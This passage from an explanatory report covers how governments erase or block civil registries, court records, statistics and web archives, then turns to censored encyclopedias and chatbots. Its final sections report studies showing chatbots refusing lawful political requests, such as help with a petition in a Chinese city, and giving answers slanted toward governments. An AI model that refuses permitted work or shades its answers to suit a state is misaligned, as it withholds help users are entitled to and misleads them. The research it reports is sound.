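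Household lists gave officials another way to control who counted as a resident. Fortify Rights' *Genocide by Attrition* (2022) reports that immigration officers and border police have surveyed Rohingya homes in northern Rakhine every year since the 1990s to update each household's "family list". The list may be a family's best proof of where it lives, but an officer can leave out a son who is away on the day of the survey. Because birth certificates are also restricted, children may have no proof of who their parents are.

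In 2017 Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh, where they cannot get citizenship either, according to WGCU's *The U.N.'s top court rules Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya* (2026). On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. In its judgment, *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the court examined citizenship and birth certificates under discriminatory laws and policies, and treated legal discrimination as relevant to whether Myanmar intended genocide. This was the first time the court had addressed the rights of stateless people, according to Stewart's *In Gambia v. Myanmar, the ICJ Links Statelessness to Genocide* (2026).

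The court ordered Myanmar to let the Rohingya return safely and to pay compensation where restitution is impossible. The court cannot enforce this order, and the UN Security Council has never used its power to enforce one of the court's judgments, as Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026) explains. Returning would not in itself make the Rohingya citizens. The government still keeps the citizenship records, but an armed group, the Arakan Army, now controls most of Rakhine, the state the Rohingya came from.

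### Nicaragua's opponents

Daniel Ortega's government in Nicaragua used its registries to punish named opponents. On 9 February 2023 it flew 222 political prisoners to the United States. The constitution prohibited taking nationality from anyone born Nicaraguan, so the National Assembly approved an amendment that morning in less than half an hour. The amendment needed a second vote the following year, but the Assembly passed Law 1145 to apply it the same day. Within a week the courts had stripped 317 people of their nationality: the 222 prisoners, a bishop who had refused to leave, and 94 others who had no notice of any case against them. These details come from *Exile and civil death* (2023), a report by FIDH, an international federation of human rights groups.

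Another 135 prisoners lost their nationality when Nicaragua expelled them to Guatemala in September 2024. That brought the total to 452, according to a UN-appointed panel, the Group of Human Rights Experts on Nicaragua (2026). Most became stateless. The 1961 convention on reducing statelessness forbids this, and Nicaragua had joined it ten years before the first removals of nationality.

Officials then started removing these people from other records. At least 43 of the first 317 asked for documents such as birth certificates, identity cards or university records, and were told these "did not exist". Vilma Núñez, a human rights lawyer who stayed in the country, had drawn a pension for 22 years. In March 2023 two officials told her she was not in the social security system, and in June a clinic refused her monthly medication for the same reason. The Supreme Court barred 26 of the 317 from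 working as lawyers or notaries for life.

The deletions also affected people no court had named, because a parent's or seller's name appears in other people's records. FIDH cites cases in which officials erased the birth registrations of opponents' children. One exiled woman told the UN panel that her son's father had filled out the forms for the boy's passport and paid the fee, then learned he would have to go to Managua because she did not appear in official records.

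Outsiders cannot tell whether officials deleted all these entries or only blocked access to them. At least some data remain, because when an acquaintance looked up a woman whom the government had barred from returning, the system showed the ban as a penalty for criticizing the government. If most entries are only blocked, a later government could restore them quickly. In its *Oral Update* (2025), the panel called for action against Nicaragua at the International Court of Justice.

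### Kuwait's review of nationality files

The largest current campaign to revoke citizenship is in Kuwait. *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 2,193 in new decrees* (Basir, 2026) reports that the government revoked the citizenship of more than 71,059 people between March 2024 and April 2026, not counting wives and descendants who lost theirs as a result. Press reports from May to October 2026 add about 3,000 people, including 415 in *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 415 people in latest crackdown* (The National, 2026). Kuwait has about 1.5 million citizens, so the campaign has directly affected roughly one in twenty. Basir cites no official source for the total, but it is plausible given that almost 50,000 people lost their citizenship in 2025 alone.

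Kuwait's government describes its campaign of citizenship revocations as a review of nationality files that leaves "no one exempt". According to The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2,000 people in latest crackdown* (2026), the law allows revocation for fraud or unauthorized dual nationality, but also for acts against the state's "supreme interests". The official gazette did not give the specific grounds for the June decrees.

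Fraud probably explains some of the cases, but it cannot explain the decision to revoke citizenship granted to foreign wives since 1987, which applies whether or not the women lied. Basir reports that Human Rights Watch found at least three cases that appeared politically motivated. That is very few among 71,000, though a power this broad could easily be used against critics later.

In Kuwait, the interior minister chairs the committee that investigates nationality and also recommends decrees to the cabinet (Soomro, 2026, *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 30 individuals in latest review*). However, the gazette prints the names of the people who lose their citizenship. A future government that wanted to reverse the decisions could start from that list, but Nicaragua's exiles may not have one.

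### Assam and the burden of proof

A state can exclude people from a new register without deleting anyone from the old ones. In Assam, in north-east India, residents had to apply to be listed in a register of citizens. They needed old documents showing that they or their ancestors had lived in India before a cut-off date decades earlier, and those relying on an ancestor also had to prove they were related. Such proof is hard to provide for people who were born at home, never went to school or moved after a flood. People left off the register could appeal to a tribunal, but they still had to prove their citizenship.

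The burden of proof matters because some citizens will always lack papers. Suppose ten million citizens apply and 95 per cent can prove their status. If applicants have to prove citizenship, the other half a million are left off the register, but they would be on it if the state had to prove that they were foreigners. A government can therefore exclude a large group by choosing a standard of proof that the group's members are less likely to meet, and each refusal will look like a routine decision about documents.

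### Losing a house through the registry

On 15 February 2023, a Nicaraguan court stripped 94 people of their nationality, including Ernesto Medina, a former university rector. He and his eleven siblings had inherited a house from their mother and sold it in 2022. After the ruling, the buyer could not register the purchase because Medina's name was on the deed. Police later occupied the house, and the government confiscated it. According to FIDH, the authorities had seized at least 78 properties belonging to denationalized people or their relatives by August 2023. FIDH also reports that officials erased property records.

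Syria's Law 10 of 2018 allowed Bashar al-Assad's government to take property without naming the owners. The government could designate a redevelopment zone by decree, and owners who were not in the land registry then had a limited time to file proof. The war had driven millions of people from their homes, often without their deeds, and had damaged or destroyed some land registries. Refugees could ask a relative to file for them, but the relative might be afraid to approach the authorities on behalf of someone who had fled. The government later extended the deadline, but this was little help to owners who had no documents or could not safely contact an office.

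Confiscated property is harder to restore than citizenship. Putting a citizen back on the register usually takes nothing from anyone else, but after a few years a confiscated house may belong to someone who bought it in good faith, or a developer may have replaced it with a tower block. A later government can then often only pay compensation.

### Proving status again

The best evidence for restoring someone's status is an older version of the register. Slovenia's remedies depended on who had been registered as a permanent resident on particular dates in 1990 and 1991, so officials had to be able to look up the old entries. The 2010 law also required proof that a person had actually lived in Slovenia, which it defined by family, work and social ties. It excused absences that the erasure had caused; otherwise, the state could have refused people because it had deported them.

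Personal papers help most if an official issued them before the deletion. At least one Rohingya refugee family has kept a grandfather's national registration card, of a type issued after 1951. Even the receipts for surrendered white cards show that the state once issued the holder a document. Schools, employers, churches and foreign consulates may also have recorded a person's name, birthplace or parents. These records do not confer citizenship, but a court can reconstruct the missing entry from several that agree.

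When Belgrade's forces withdrew from Kosovo in 1999, Serbian officials took many of its civil and land records to Serbia, leaving some people without an accessible record of their birth, marriage or property. Kosovo later received certified copies of the civil registers under an agreement brokered by the European Union. The registers could be copied because they had been moved rather than burned, but Serbia also had to cooperate. A duplicate held by a neutral institution from the start would have avoided years of negotiation.

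### Paper registers and central databases

Most countries used to keep civil registers as bound books in local offices. Many have since moved them into one national database, which affects how easily a government can remove someone from the register.

| | Paper books in local offices | Central digital database |
|---|---|---|
| Who can alter an entry | The local registrar, one book at a time | An administrator, for the whole country |
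| What trace remains | Crossings-out, changed ink, missing pages, sometimes a duplicate elsewhere | A log, if the administrator cannot edit it, and older backups |
| What a citizen can keep | A stamped certificate | A card that officials check against the database, or a digitally signed certificate |

Paper records are safer from a ruler than a database only if some registrars refuse or delay orders, as some South African officials did when told to destroy their files. Local control did not protect the people erased from Slovenia's records, because the municipalities carried out the deletions themselves. But a ruler needs far fewer people to cooperate when the records are in a database. One administrator can block a person's identity number, and every pension office, land registry and consulate that relies on it will turn that person away.

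A database also has advantages for citizens. A fire in one town hall cannot destroy the only copy, and a corrupt local clerk may find it harder to change an entry unnoticed. A good log records which account made each change and when, which a paper book rarely does. The log is weak evidence if the people who delete records can also edit it, so to be reliable it needs tamper-evident storage or an independent copy.

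A digitally signed birth certificate protects citizens better than a card that officials must check online, which becomes useless as soon as someone blocks the holder's database entry. Anyone with the registry's public key can check that the registry issued the certificate and that nobody has altered it since, without consulting the database. Officials at home may still refuse it, but a foreign government or a later court could use it as proof of the birth that the registry once recorded.

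## Deleting and blocking records online

An investigator can learn less from a missing web page than from a burned file, because the same error message can appear whether a censor removed the page, a hacker erased the server or the owner stopped paying for hosting.

### Where a copy may survive

| What happens | Where a copy may remain |
|---|---|
| Removal: the owner takes a page off its website | On the owner's internal systems |
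| Blocking: internet providers stop people in one country from reaching a site | On the original server, which readers abroad can still use |
| Deletion at the source: someone erases the underlying database | Only in backups and in copies that others made earlier |
| Seizure of a domain: the state takes over a site's address | On the publisher's server, which can move to a new address, although old links break |
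| Deletion by frightened users | On other people's devices, or nowhere |

Outsiders can rule out some explanations for a page's disappearance. If the page opens from a foreign connection but not from a domestic one, someone is probably blocking it. Public registration records may show that the domain has a new owner. It is much harder to tell whether a page was only taken offline or its data were also deleted, because only people with access to the server can check whether the data are still there.

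### Chinese court judgments and academic databases

China's Supreme People's Court opened a public website for judgments, China Judgments Online, in 2013. By 2020 it held more than 100 million documents. Lawyers searched it for similar cases, and researchers used it to study how courts treated protesters or people who sued the government. Between 2020 and 2023, the number of judgments courts posted each year fell by well over half. Courts also took down many older judgments, including those in death penalty and state security cases.

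The site's running total is a poor measure of this decline, because it can keep growing while courts withhold most new judgments. The share of each year's decided cases that courts have posted is a better measure. Courts upload late, so the latest year always looks worse than it will eventually be, and researchers should count each year's postings after the same delay.

Counts of court judgments posted online also need a separate figure for each type of case. Suppose courts post 900,000 judgments on unpaid loans and 100,000 on lawsuits against officials in one year, then 990,000 and 10,000 the next. The total is still a million, but nine-tenths of the judgments on lawsuits against officials are missing.

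Chinese legal scholars objected when the court's plan for a national judgments database open only to court staff became public in late 2023. The court said the public site would continue, and cited privacy and the commercial misuse of judgments as reasons for posting fewer. Judgments can expose a person's debts or illnesses, but courts could protect privacy by removing names. In 2024 the court opened a much smaller public collection of cases that it selects.

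The withheld judgments presumably remain in the courts' own systems, so a later government could publish them. For now, researchers depend on bulk copies that universities and companies downloaded earlier, and only the copies outside China are independent of the government.

China has also restricted what foreigners can read. In April 2023 CNKI, the country's main academic database, cut many foreign universities off from its dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. Subscribers in China kept their access, so a scholar there can still look up a figure for a foreign colleague, though doing so may be risky.

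### Censorship and commercial decay

In 2024 the Chinese writer He Jiayan reported that searches for well-known people returned almost no Chinese pages from the years around 2000. His essay, which spread widely as evidence of erasure, soon disappeared. Some of the old pages may still exist, however, because a search engine shows only the pages it has indexed.

Much of the loss probably has commercial causes. Companies close old blogging services that no longer earn money, and Tianya, once one of China's largest forums, went offline in 2023 when its owner could not pay its bills. Old pages disappear in free countries too. The Pew Research Center found that 38 per cent of a sample of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later. But censorship makes the loss worse. A Chinese company can be punished for an old post on its site, so closing an archive may be cheaper than checking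 it.

Researchers can distinguish censorship from ordinary decay by comparing pages of the same age on the same site. Suppose a forum once had 1,000 threads about cooking and 1,000 about protests, and 600 cooking threads survive but only 100 protest threads do. If ordinary decay were the only cause, about 600 protest threads should have survived. The 500 additional protest threads probably disappeared because of their subject, although users may have deleted some of their own threads out of fear.

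Scores of reports by news organizations in Indian-administered Kashmir have disappeared from the web. In *The Vanishing Record* (2026), Mursal describes searching for one of her own early reports in the newspaper *Greater Kashmir* and finding only broken links. Managers at several newspapers blamed website redesigns and server moves, which are common causes of such losses. But editors also blamed internet shutdowns, and one reporter noticed the gaps only as connections returned after about six months. A government can therefore damage an archive by cutting off the internet, without ordering anyone to delete anything. Floods in 2014 had already destroyed some of the paper collections that could have replaced the missing pages.

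### Memorial's databases

In December 2021, Russia's Supreme Court ordered International Memorial, the country's best-known organization for research on Soviet repression, to close. The formal ground was that it had failed to label its publications as the work of a "foreign agent". In court, a prosecutor also accused it of creating a false image of the Soviet Union as a terrorist state.

Memorial's largest database, compiled from regional memorial books and other sources, lists more than three million victims of Soviet repression. It stayed online after Memorial's closure. Memorial had also distributed earlier versions on compact discs, and courts cannot recall copies held by libraries in other countries. Police seized hard drives from Memorial's St Petersburg office in 2008 but later returned them, so that raid did not destroy the collection either.

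Memorial's closure does more damage to future work. Its staff corrected entries, answered relatives' questions and collected family papers, none of which a saved copy of the database can replace. Former members have continued some of the work in Russia and abroad, but people in Russia may be afraid to send them documents.

### Lawsuits over missing soldiers

Russian courts have selectively removed records that journalists used to estimate losses in the war against Ukraine. When a soldier disappears, his family or his unit can ask a court to declare him missing or dead, and the court's website normally lists the case. Mediazona's *The invisible army* (2025) counted almost 90,000 such claims for missing servicemen. Claims had begun to rise only in mid-2024, and courts were handling the cases far faster than journalists could confirm individual deaths.

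Most of the entries then disappeared. Mediazona later counted 111,569 cases over three years in which someone asked a court to declare a person missing or dead, according to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media. Only 41,512 were still public, so about 63 per cent were no longer available. In 50 regions, court websites showed no such cases for 2025.

People go missing in peacetime too, so a region should have at least a few cases a year, not zero. A technical fault is a poor explanation for those zeros, because it would be unlikely to affect only one type of lawsuit on so many websites. The court with the most cases, in the Rostov region, had received 4,025 since the start of 2024 and now showed 102, according to the Ukrainian site Комментарии Украина. In February 2025 that court's press service had linked the wave of claims to missing servicemen.

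Taking an entry off a website does not cancel the ruling, and the paper file should still be at the court. Mediazona's counts survive because its journalists collected the entries while they were public, but they can't collect entries for cases that courts no longer post.

### Sabotage or convenient loss

Russia also lost court records when the pro-Ukrainian group BO Team hacked Pravosudiye ("justice"), the national system for court files, on 7 October 2024. The attack disabled the system for about a month, and the Audit Chamber, the state's financial inspectorate, later reported that the attack had deleted data. Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrainian hacker attack on Russian judicial system in 2024* (2025) puts the loss at 89 million records, or 33 per cent of the archive.

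According to Antoniuk, in *Attack claimed by pro-Ukraine hackers*, the system kept all its data and backups in a single data centre, and its websites had not had an external security check since 2015. The government had allocated 65.2 billion roubles to the system since 2003. Russian media reported that the files should still be on the websites of individual courts but would be difficult to recombine into one archive. These local copies protect the files against hackers but not against the government, since courts later removed the cases of missing soldiers from the same websites.

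An outsider can seldom prove what happened in such a case, because the institution that lost the data controls the server logs and backups that would show it. Hackers have a reason to exaggerate the damage. An agency may play it down to avoid blame, or may blame the hackers for files it had already lost or wanted to lose. The court archive most likely lost its files to sabotage made worse by neglect. Hackers claimed the attack, a state auditor confirmed the deletion in a report that embarrassed other officials, and nobody has reported that the missing third consisted mainly of political cases.

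Russia plans to replace the system. The plan, which Supreme Court chairman Igor Krasnov has approved, requires at least two separate data centres, according to the Russian technology site CNews. The first version is due to start in 2028 and handle 80 per cent of all cases by 2030. A second data centre would make it harder for hackers to destroy the archive, but the government would control both.

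### The missing Rosstat files

Hackers attacked Rosstat, Russia's federal statistics service, between 29 October and 1 November 2026. Silent Crow, a pro-Ukrainian group, and the Belarusian Cyber Partisans said they had accessed about 25,000 computers and servers, copied 23 terabytes of data and destroyed part of the agency's internal network, according to The Insider's *Hackers say they stole 23 terabytes from Russia’s state statistics agency*. Rosstat confirmed the attack but said it had found no sign that anyone had compromised its databases or taken legally protected information.

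Rosstat announced on 5 November that its website was working again. The next day The Moscow Times reported that most of the statistics in Excel format were missing. The links were still on the pages, but clicking them produced an error. The affected sections included prices, population, wages, education and transport. Some PDF files and older data remained, as did figures on a separate government statistics portal. The site's most recent news item dated from 13 March, which suggests that staff had restored the pages from a backup more than seven months old.

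The range of missing files is evidence against a deliberate purge. An official using the attack as cover would have little reason to remove transport and education tables, and Rosstat had already closed the most sensitive demographic series. The attack also delayed figures that Rosstat normally publishes without difficulty. Interfax reports that Rosstat gave its data suppliers until 13 November to submit some forms and kept parts of its network isolated for checks. Rosstat could therefore have had intact files that it was not yet ready to put back online.

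Some figures returned within weeks. Rosstat published October's inflation rate on 25 November, twelve days late, according to Interfax's *Инфляция в РФ в октябре составила 0,99%, годовой показатель ускорился до 6,87%* (2026). It had also resumed publishing weekly inflation. But Interfax reported that Rosstat had moved the October report on industrial output from 25 November to 30 December and postponed data on producer prices and company finances. Rosstat promised a regular schedule by the end of the year. The attack could still become an excuse for withholding data, for example if Rosstat restores transport tables but not wage tables.

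Rosstat's claim that nobody took protected data looks doubtful. Data from the attack were circulating by late November 2026, and Eurasia Review's *Moscow Increasingly Flying Blind*, an analysis first published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, says close study has shown them to be "quite trustworthy". The federal property registry also denied a leak in January 2025, after Silent Crow published about 82,000 rows of data, but journalists checked a random sample of 15 people and found their details were authentic.

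News reports based on the leak put Russian military deaths in Ukraine at more than 700,000, about twice the 352,000 that journalists had estimated from inheritance cases. Because of this gap, researchers need to establish which deaths Rosstat's categories include before they rely on the higher figure. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that only the defence ministry could be trusted on the subject.

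The hackers damaged the state's copy of its statistics and created another outside its control. However, the stolen files have poor provenance, because the hackers are hostile to the government and could have changed them. Researchers can check them against tables that Rosstat published before closing a series.

The leak also shows that the government withholds more data from its own officials than the statistics law requires. Ministries and regional leaders complained that they could not get data they needed. The officials who decide on such requests, typically deputy prime ministers or above, often refused them. Local officials then have to guess, and they include their guesses in the reports they send to Moscow.

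### Belarus

After mass protests against Alexander Lukashenko's government in 2020, the Belarusian authorities attacked the sources that historians would later use to reconstruct the protests. *Digital authoritarianism and historians in exile* (Bratachkin, 2026) lists eight methods they used.

The authorities in Belarus seize the domains of independent news media and block their content, and platforms that hold sensitive information are hit by hacking and other cyberattacks. These actions make collections unreachable or damage them directly. After a seizure, an editor abroad can often republish the archive at a new address, but only if someone outside Belarus has the files.

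The authorities apply the legal label "extremist" to social media channels, academic publications and institutions, publishing projects, and activity on Wikipedia. People who keep or share listed material risk punishment, so many delete it themselves. The national list of extremist materials existed before 2020 and now includes academic works and the accounts of historians who have fled the country.

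The last two methods are controlling the state archives and destroying the archives and digital collections of non-governmental organizations. A later government can open the state archives, but the destroyed collections may have held the only copies of an organization's interviews.

Some protesters also deleted their own photographs, because police used pictures of the demonstrations to identify participants and could force people to hand over their phones and storage devices. Others blurred faces in images they had already published or moved the originals to hidden archives with restricted access. Soviet citizens had inked over faces in books mainly to protect themselves, but Belarusians who delete photographs may also be protecting the people in them.

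The same fear affected people documenting police violence, recording oral histories and trying to identify perpetrators and victims. A blurred photograph still shows that a crowd gathered on a particular street, but it may no longer help a prosecutor identify an officer who beat someone there or find the victim.

### Federal web pages in the United States

US agencies have removed thousands of web pages and some datasets since President Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, many of them after his orders on gender and diversity. Unlike historians in Belarus, Americans could sue to get pages back and could openly copy the rest.

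In February 2025 a federal judge ordered health agencies to restore web pages that doctors had relied on. The agencies complied, but posted notices on some pages to disown the content. The agriculture department later agreed to restore pages on climate change after farmers sued. Daily Kos, a left-wing blog, reports that some health data came back without its figures on race and ethnicity.

Daily Kos also describes how the State Department deleted posts from before 20 January 2025 from its X accounts, including those of embassies. A department spokesperson said that "all archived content will be preserved" in line with federal records law. The blog accepts that this is technically legal, since people can still request the posts under the Freedom of Information Act. But they may have to pay and wait for posts that used to be free, and sue if the department does not answer. The blog wrongly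 claims that "all climate data" is gone; federal agencies still publish a great deal of it.

In early 2026 the Central Intelligence Agency stopped publishing the World Factbook, its reference work on every country, and took down about six decades of past editions. Lawyers in asylum cases had cited it as evidence of conditions in their clients' home countries. Old editions survive in libraries and web archives, and anyone in the United States may republish them because federal government works have no copyright there. However, they cannot give an asylum lawyer in 2030 the current information a case will need.

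To guard against such losses, a volunteer group of libraries and archives has copied federal websites around the end of each presidential term since 2008. In early 2025, Harvard Law School's library released a copy of the datasets listed on data.gov, the government's data catalogue. These copies keep published material available if the government deletes it, but volunteers cannot run a national health survey if an agency stops running it.

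### How web archives work and fail

A web archive collects pages with a crawler, a program that starts from a list of addresses, requests each page as a browser would, and follows the links it finds to more pages. The archive stores each reply from the server under the page's address and the date and time of capture. When a reader opens an old page, software changes the links so that they lead to other saved pages instead of the live site.

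A web archive can be incomplete in ways that are easy to miss. A crawler may save a page but not the spreadsheet linked from it. It usually cannot fill in a search form, so it misses most databases. A general web archive is therefore a poor substitute for Mediazona's own collection of court entries. If an agency changes a page twice between visits, the crawler misses the version in between. An archived page may also combine text captured in March with an image captured in June, so an investigator using it as evidence has to check the date of each part.

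Website owners can block an archive's crawlers or ask it to hide its existing copies. Some news publishers and platforms now block archives because they fear that AI companies will collect training text from the archived copies. Governments can also block access to an archive, as China does with the Internet Archive, a non-profit library in San Francisco that runs the largest public web archive, the Wayback Machine. In 2015, Russia tried to block one archived page and made the whole Wayback Machine inaccessible to many users there, because encryption prevented internet providers from seeing which page a reader had requested.

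The Internet Archive has also faced expensive lawsuits. Book publishers won a case over its lending of scanned books, and record companies sued over its digitized recordings. Neither case concerned saved web pages, but large enough damages could have threatened the organization that keeps them. In October 2024, hackers stole data on the Internet Archive's users, and other attacks forced its website offline. The saved pages survived, but for several days nobody could use the Wayback Machine to check whether a government had changed its website.

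## State-approved encyclopedias and chatbots

Russia's state archives put the Politburo's order for the Katyn shootings online in 2010. Yet according to The Economist's *The Kremlin is rewriting Wikipedia*, the article on the massacre in Ruwiki, a censored copy of Russian-language Wikipedia, casts doubt on the archive documents. Few people open archive files. Most rely on reference works to learn that an event happened, what to call it and where to read more, so a government can keep them away from a record without altering or destroying it. Chatbots now serve much the same purpose, and a state can also influence their answers.

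### Ruwiki's edits

Vladimir Medeyko, who had led the organization that supported Russian Wikipedia, launched Ruwiki in June 2023 with a copy of Wikipedia's 1.9 million Russian articles. He told Novaya Gazeta Europe that adapting them to Russian law starts with "deleting everything that raises even the slightest doubt", and that lawyers advise later. The Signpost (2025), a newspaper written by Wikipedia editors, reports an estimated investment of 2 billion roubles (about $22 million) and links it to Yury Kovalchuk, a media owner close to Vladimir Putin.

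Three accounts made many of the changes that Novaya Gazeta Europe found:

- Beginner6767 removed links to independent news outlets, and heavily censored the article on Anatoly Chepiga, an intelligence officer implicated in the poisoning of the former spy Sergei Skripal. Ruwiki's version does not mention the poisoning.
- Vakha87 removed prisoners' descriptions of torture by Russian law enforcement.
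- Blurs brought articles on sanctions, the occupied Zaporizhzhia region and a 2007 speech by Putin into line with the Kremlin's position.

Ruwiki's article on Yevgeny Prigozhin, the head of the Wagner mercenary group, lost a sentence about his recruiting prisoners to fight in Ukraine. The article on George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* lost its section on the Ministry of Truth, which falsifies historical records in the novel. Removing links may do more harm than removing sentences, because it leaves readers who doubt an article with nowhere to check it.

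The censorship is uneven. Meduza's *A useless add-on* (2025) points out that Ruwiki lists all 29 investigative films that Alexei Navalny's anti-corruption foundation released between 2015 and 2023, with their viewing figures, while Russian Wikipedia mentions six.

By December 2023 the prosecutor general's list of banned Wikipedia pages had grown to about 120, and anonymous Telegram channels had intimidated active editors, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2023). Some editors avoided military subjects, and others joined Medeyko.

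### How much Ruwiki changed

*Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues, 2025) measured the changes across Ruwiki. Wikipedia keeps every past version of an article, and Ruwiki copied the version numbers along with the text, so the researchers could find the last version the two sites shared and compare it with Ruwiki's current one, much as David King compared original photographs with retouched ones.

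By September 2023 Ruwiki's editors had changed only 1.75 per cent of the articles, but those articles attracted 14.2 per cent of Russian Wikipedia's page views. Articles with changes to the text accounted for 9.6 percentage points of that, and in the rest editors had changed only such things as references, tags and images. They had changed 77.5 per cent of the articles linked to both Russia and Ukraine. A reader who tests Ruwiki on chemistry or football will find it as good as Wikipedia, which may make the altered articles more believable.

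About 53 per cent of Ruwiki's edits fell on weekdays between 8.00 and 17.00 UTC, compared with 40 per cent of Russian Wikipedia's. This suggests that Ruwiki uses paid staff, although the difference may also arise because Wikipedia's editors live in more time zones.

In *Modeling Linguistic Imprints of War Propaganda in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (2026), Vestel and Degaetano-Ortlieb used the same data to identify the words that best distinguish the two versions of 13,048 articles related to the war. A word that makes up a share *p* of one version and *q* of the other contributes *p* × log₂(*p*/*q*) bits to the difference. If "invasion" made up 0.8 per cent of the words in the original sentences and 0.1 per cent in the altered ones, it would contribute 0.008 × log₂(8), or 0.024 bits.

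About a fifth of the 50 most distinctive words in the Wikipedia versions named the war directly (for example, "invasion" and "aggression"). Ruwiki's editors deleted these words more often than they replaced them with euphemisms. They also removed Ukrainian postal codes and links to the website of Ukraine's parliament. Someone who looks up an occupied village may therefore read only that it is in Russia. Vestel and Degaetano-Ortlieb think an encyclopedia's neutral style makes such claims more credible than they would be in the news, but they did not test this on readers.

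Ruwiki has since become harder to monitor because later versions of the site hide how much editors have changed. In 2023 its pages still showed these figures, and a graphic designer, Konstantin Konovalov, used them to count 205,000 characters that had been changed, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe, or removed, according to The Economist, on freedom of speech alone. Researchers can still compare Ruwiki's articles with Wikipedia's, as long as Wikipedia keeps its old versions somewhere that Russia cannot reach. An online encyclopedia changes for every reader at once, whereas a subscriber to the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* had to cut out the old page himself.

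### Baidu Baike

China has repeatedly blocked Wikipedia. Its closest Chinese equivalent is Baidu Baike, which is run by the search company Baidu and has content that follows the government's requirements. Baidu Baike did not begin as a copy of Wikipedia, so researchers cannot identify its omissions by checking it against a shared earlier version. They can only compare how the two encyclopedias treat the same subject, and some differences would exist even between honest editors.

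The differences can carry over into software trained on these encyclopedias. Trokhymovych and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts, which found that language software associated political concepts with different adjectives depending on whether it was trained on Wikipedia or a state-regulated encyclopedia. Ruwiki's founder has announced plans to train large language models on its articles.

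### Three ways to shape a chatbot

A large language model first learns by predicting the next word in a large amount of text. If censors have removed one account of an event from the web and state media have published another thousands of times, the model will mostly learn the second. This can happen even if the developer doesn't intend it and works in a different country from the censors.

The developer then trains the model further on examples of good and bad answers, which can teach it to refuse a question, change the subject or use approved wording. This behavior is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so anyone who downloads the model gets it too.

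The company that runs a chatbot can block certain questions or answers with a separate filter, which does not affect people who run the model on their own computers. It can also choose which documents the chatbot looks up. Since October 2024, for example, Ruwiki's search has used YandexGPT, a Russian language model, to write answers from Ruwiki's own articles. The government's online services portal advertised this by email in June 2025. Meduza found that YandexGPT gave vague answers when asked what people might criticize Putin for, a question it had refused to answer a year earlier.

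Chinese rules issued in 2023 require providers of generative AI to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability, according to *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). An accurate account of the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, or of Tibet's past, could fall under these categories, although none of them is specifically about history. Under a technical standard issued in 2024, a chatbot should refuse no more than 5 per cent of a set of permitted test questions, which have to cover Chinese history. A developer therefore has to teach the chatbot acceptable answers about history rather than make it avoid the whole subject.

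### State media in training text

The best evidence on training text comes from six studies by Waight, Yang and colleagues in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). They first compared the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training language models, with articles that the Chinese state had written or selected. About 531,000 of these were newspaper articles based on government scripts, and 199,000 came from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

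About 3.1 million documents in CulturaX, or 1.64 per cent, shared long passages with these articles, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia and 16 times the number from Baidu. Among documents that mention particular leaders or political institutions, the share was as high as 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news websites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the copied text.

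CulturaX shows what is available to developers, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose what they use. Waight and colleagues therefore took 1,000 phrases typical of the state articles, each 20 words long, and gave commercial models the first ten words of each phrase. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases, at least as high a rate as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. A model is unlikely to guess such an ending by chance, so the models had probably learned these phrases in training, perhaps from copies on unofficial sites.

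Neither study shows that this text changes a model's answers. To test that, the researchers trained copies of Llama 2, an open model from Meta originally trained on little Chinese text, on different sets of Chinese documents. When asked in Chinese about China's government, a copy trained on 6,400 government-scripted articles gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80 per cent of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same topics had a weaker effect, and random Chinese web text also had some effect. Training on 64,000 scripted articles changed the model's answer in Chinese from calling China an autocracy to calling it a democracy.

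This is the only one of the six studies that changed the training text and measured the result, so it is the strongest evidence of cause and effect. But the size of the effect may not carry over to commercial models. The researchers acknowledge in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that recently added text has more influence on a model. Commercial developers also mix state media with far more text from elsewhere.

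The fourth study, also an experiment, varied only the language of the question. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. In comparisons about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3 per cent of the time. For other subjects, the figure was about 50 per cent, as expected by chance. When a language model judged the answers instead, the difference was larger in bigger models, with 84.0 per cent for GPT-4o and 72.6 per cent for GPT-3.5.

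The experiment shows that language affects the chatbots' answers, but not why. Even without state media, people who write in Chinese may think better of China's government than people who write in English. The fifth study repeated the comparison with real users' questions that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party, and found the same pattern. This makes it less likely that the researchers' own wording produced the result, but a difference in opinion between Chinese and English writers could still explain it.

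The last study, which is correlational, covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its language. The less free a country's media, the more often models gave answers favourable to those in power when asked in its own language rather than English. Countries with controlled media differ from those with free media in other ways, such as how much their citizens write online. Still, a similar pattern in so many languages is hard to explain by anything peculiar to China.

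The models in the *Nature* article are now mostly obsolete, but the researchers report in Good Authority that the findings held when they repeated the work with newer models, including GPT-5.5. They found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots in this way. Nearly all the questions were about leaders, institutions and political systems, so the results are only indirect evidence of how chatbots describe past events.

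### What Chinese models refuse

Liu and colleagues tested how later training and filters affect chatbots' responses to political requests. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and varied only the names of the cities and the government. Four Chinese-developed models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi) refused 86 per cent of the requests about China, 24 per cent of those about a foreign democracy and 29 per cent of those about a fictional place. Kimi, for instance, explained how to organize a petition in a Canadian city but not in a Chinese one.

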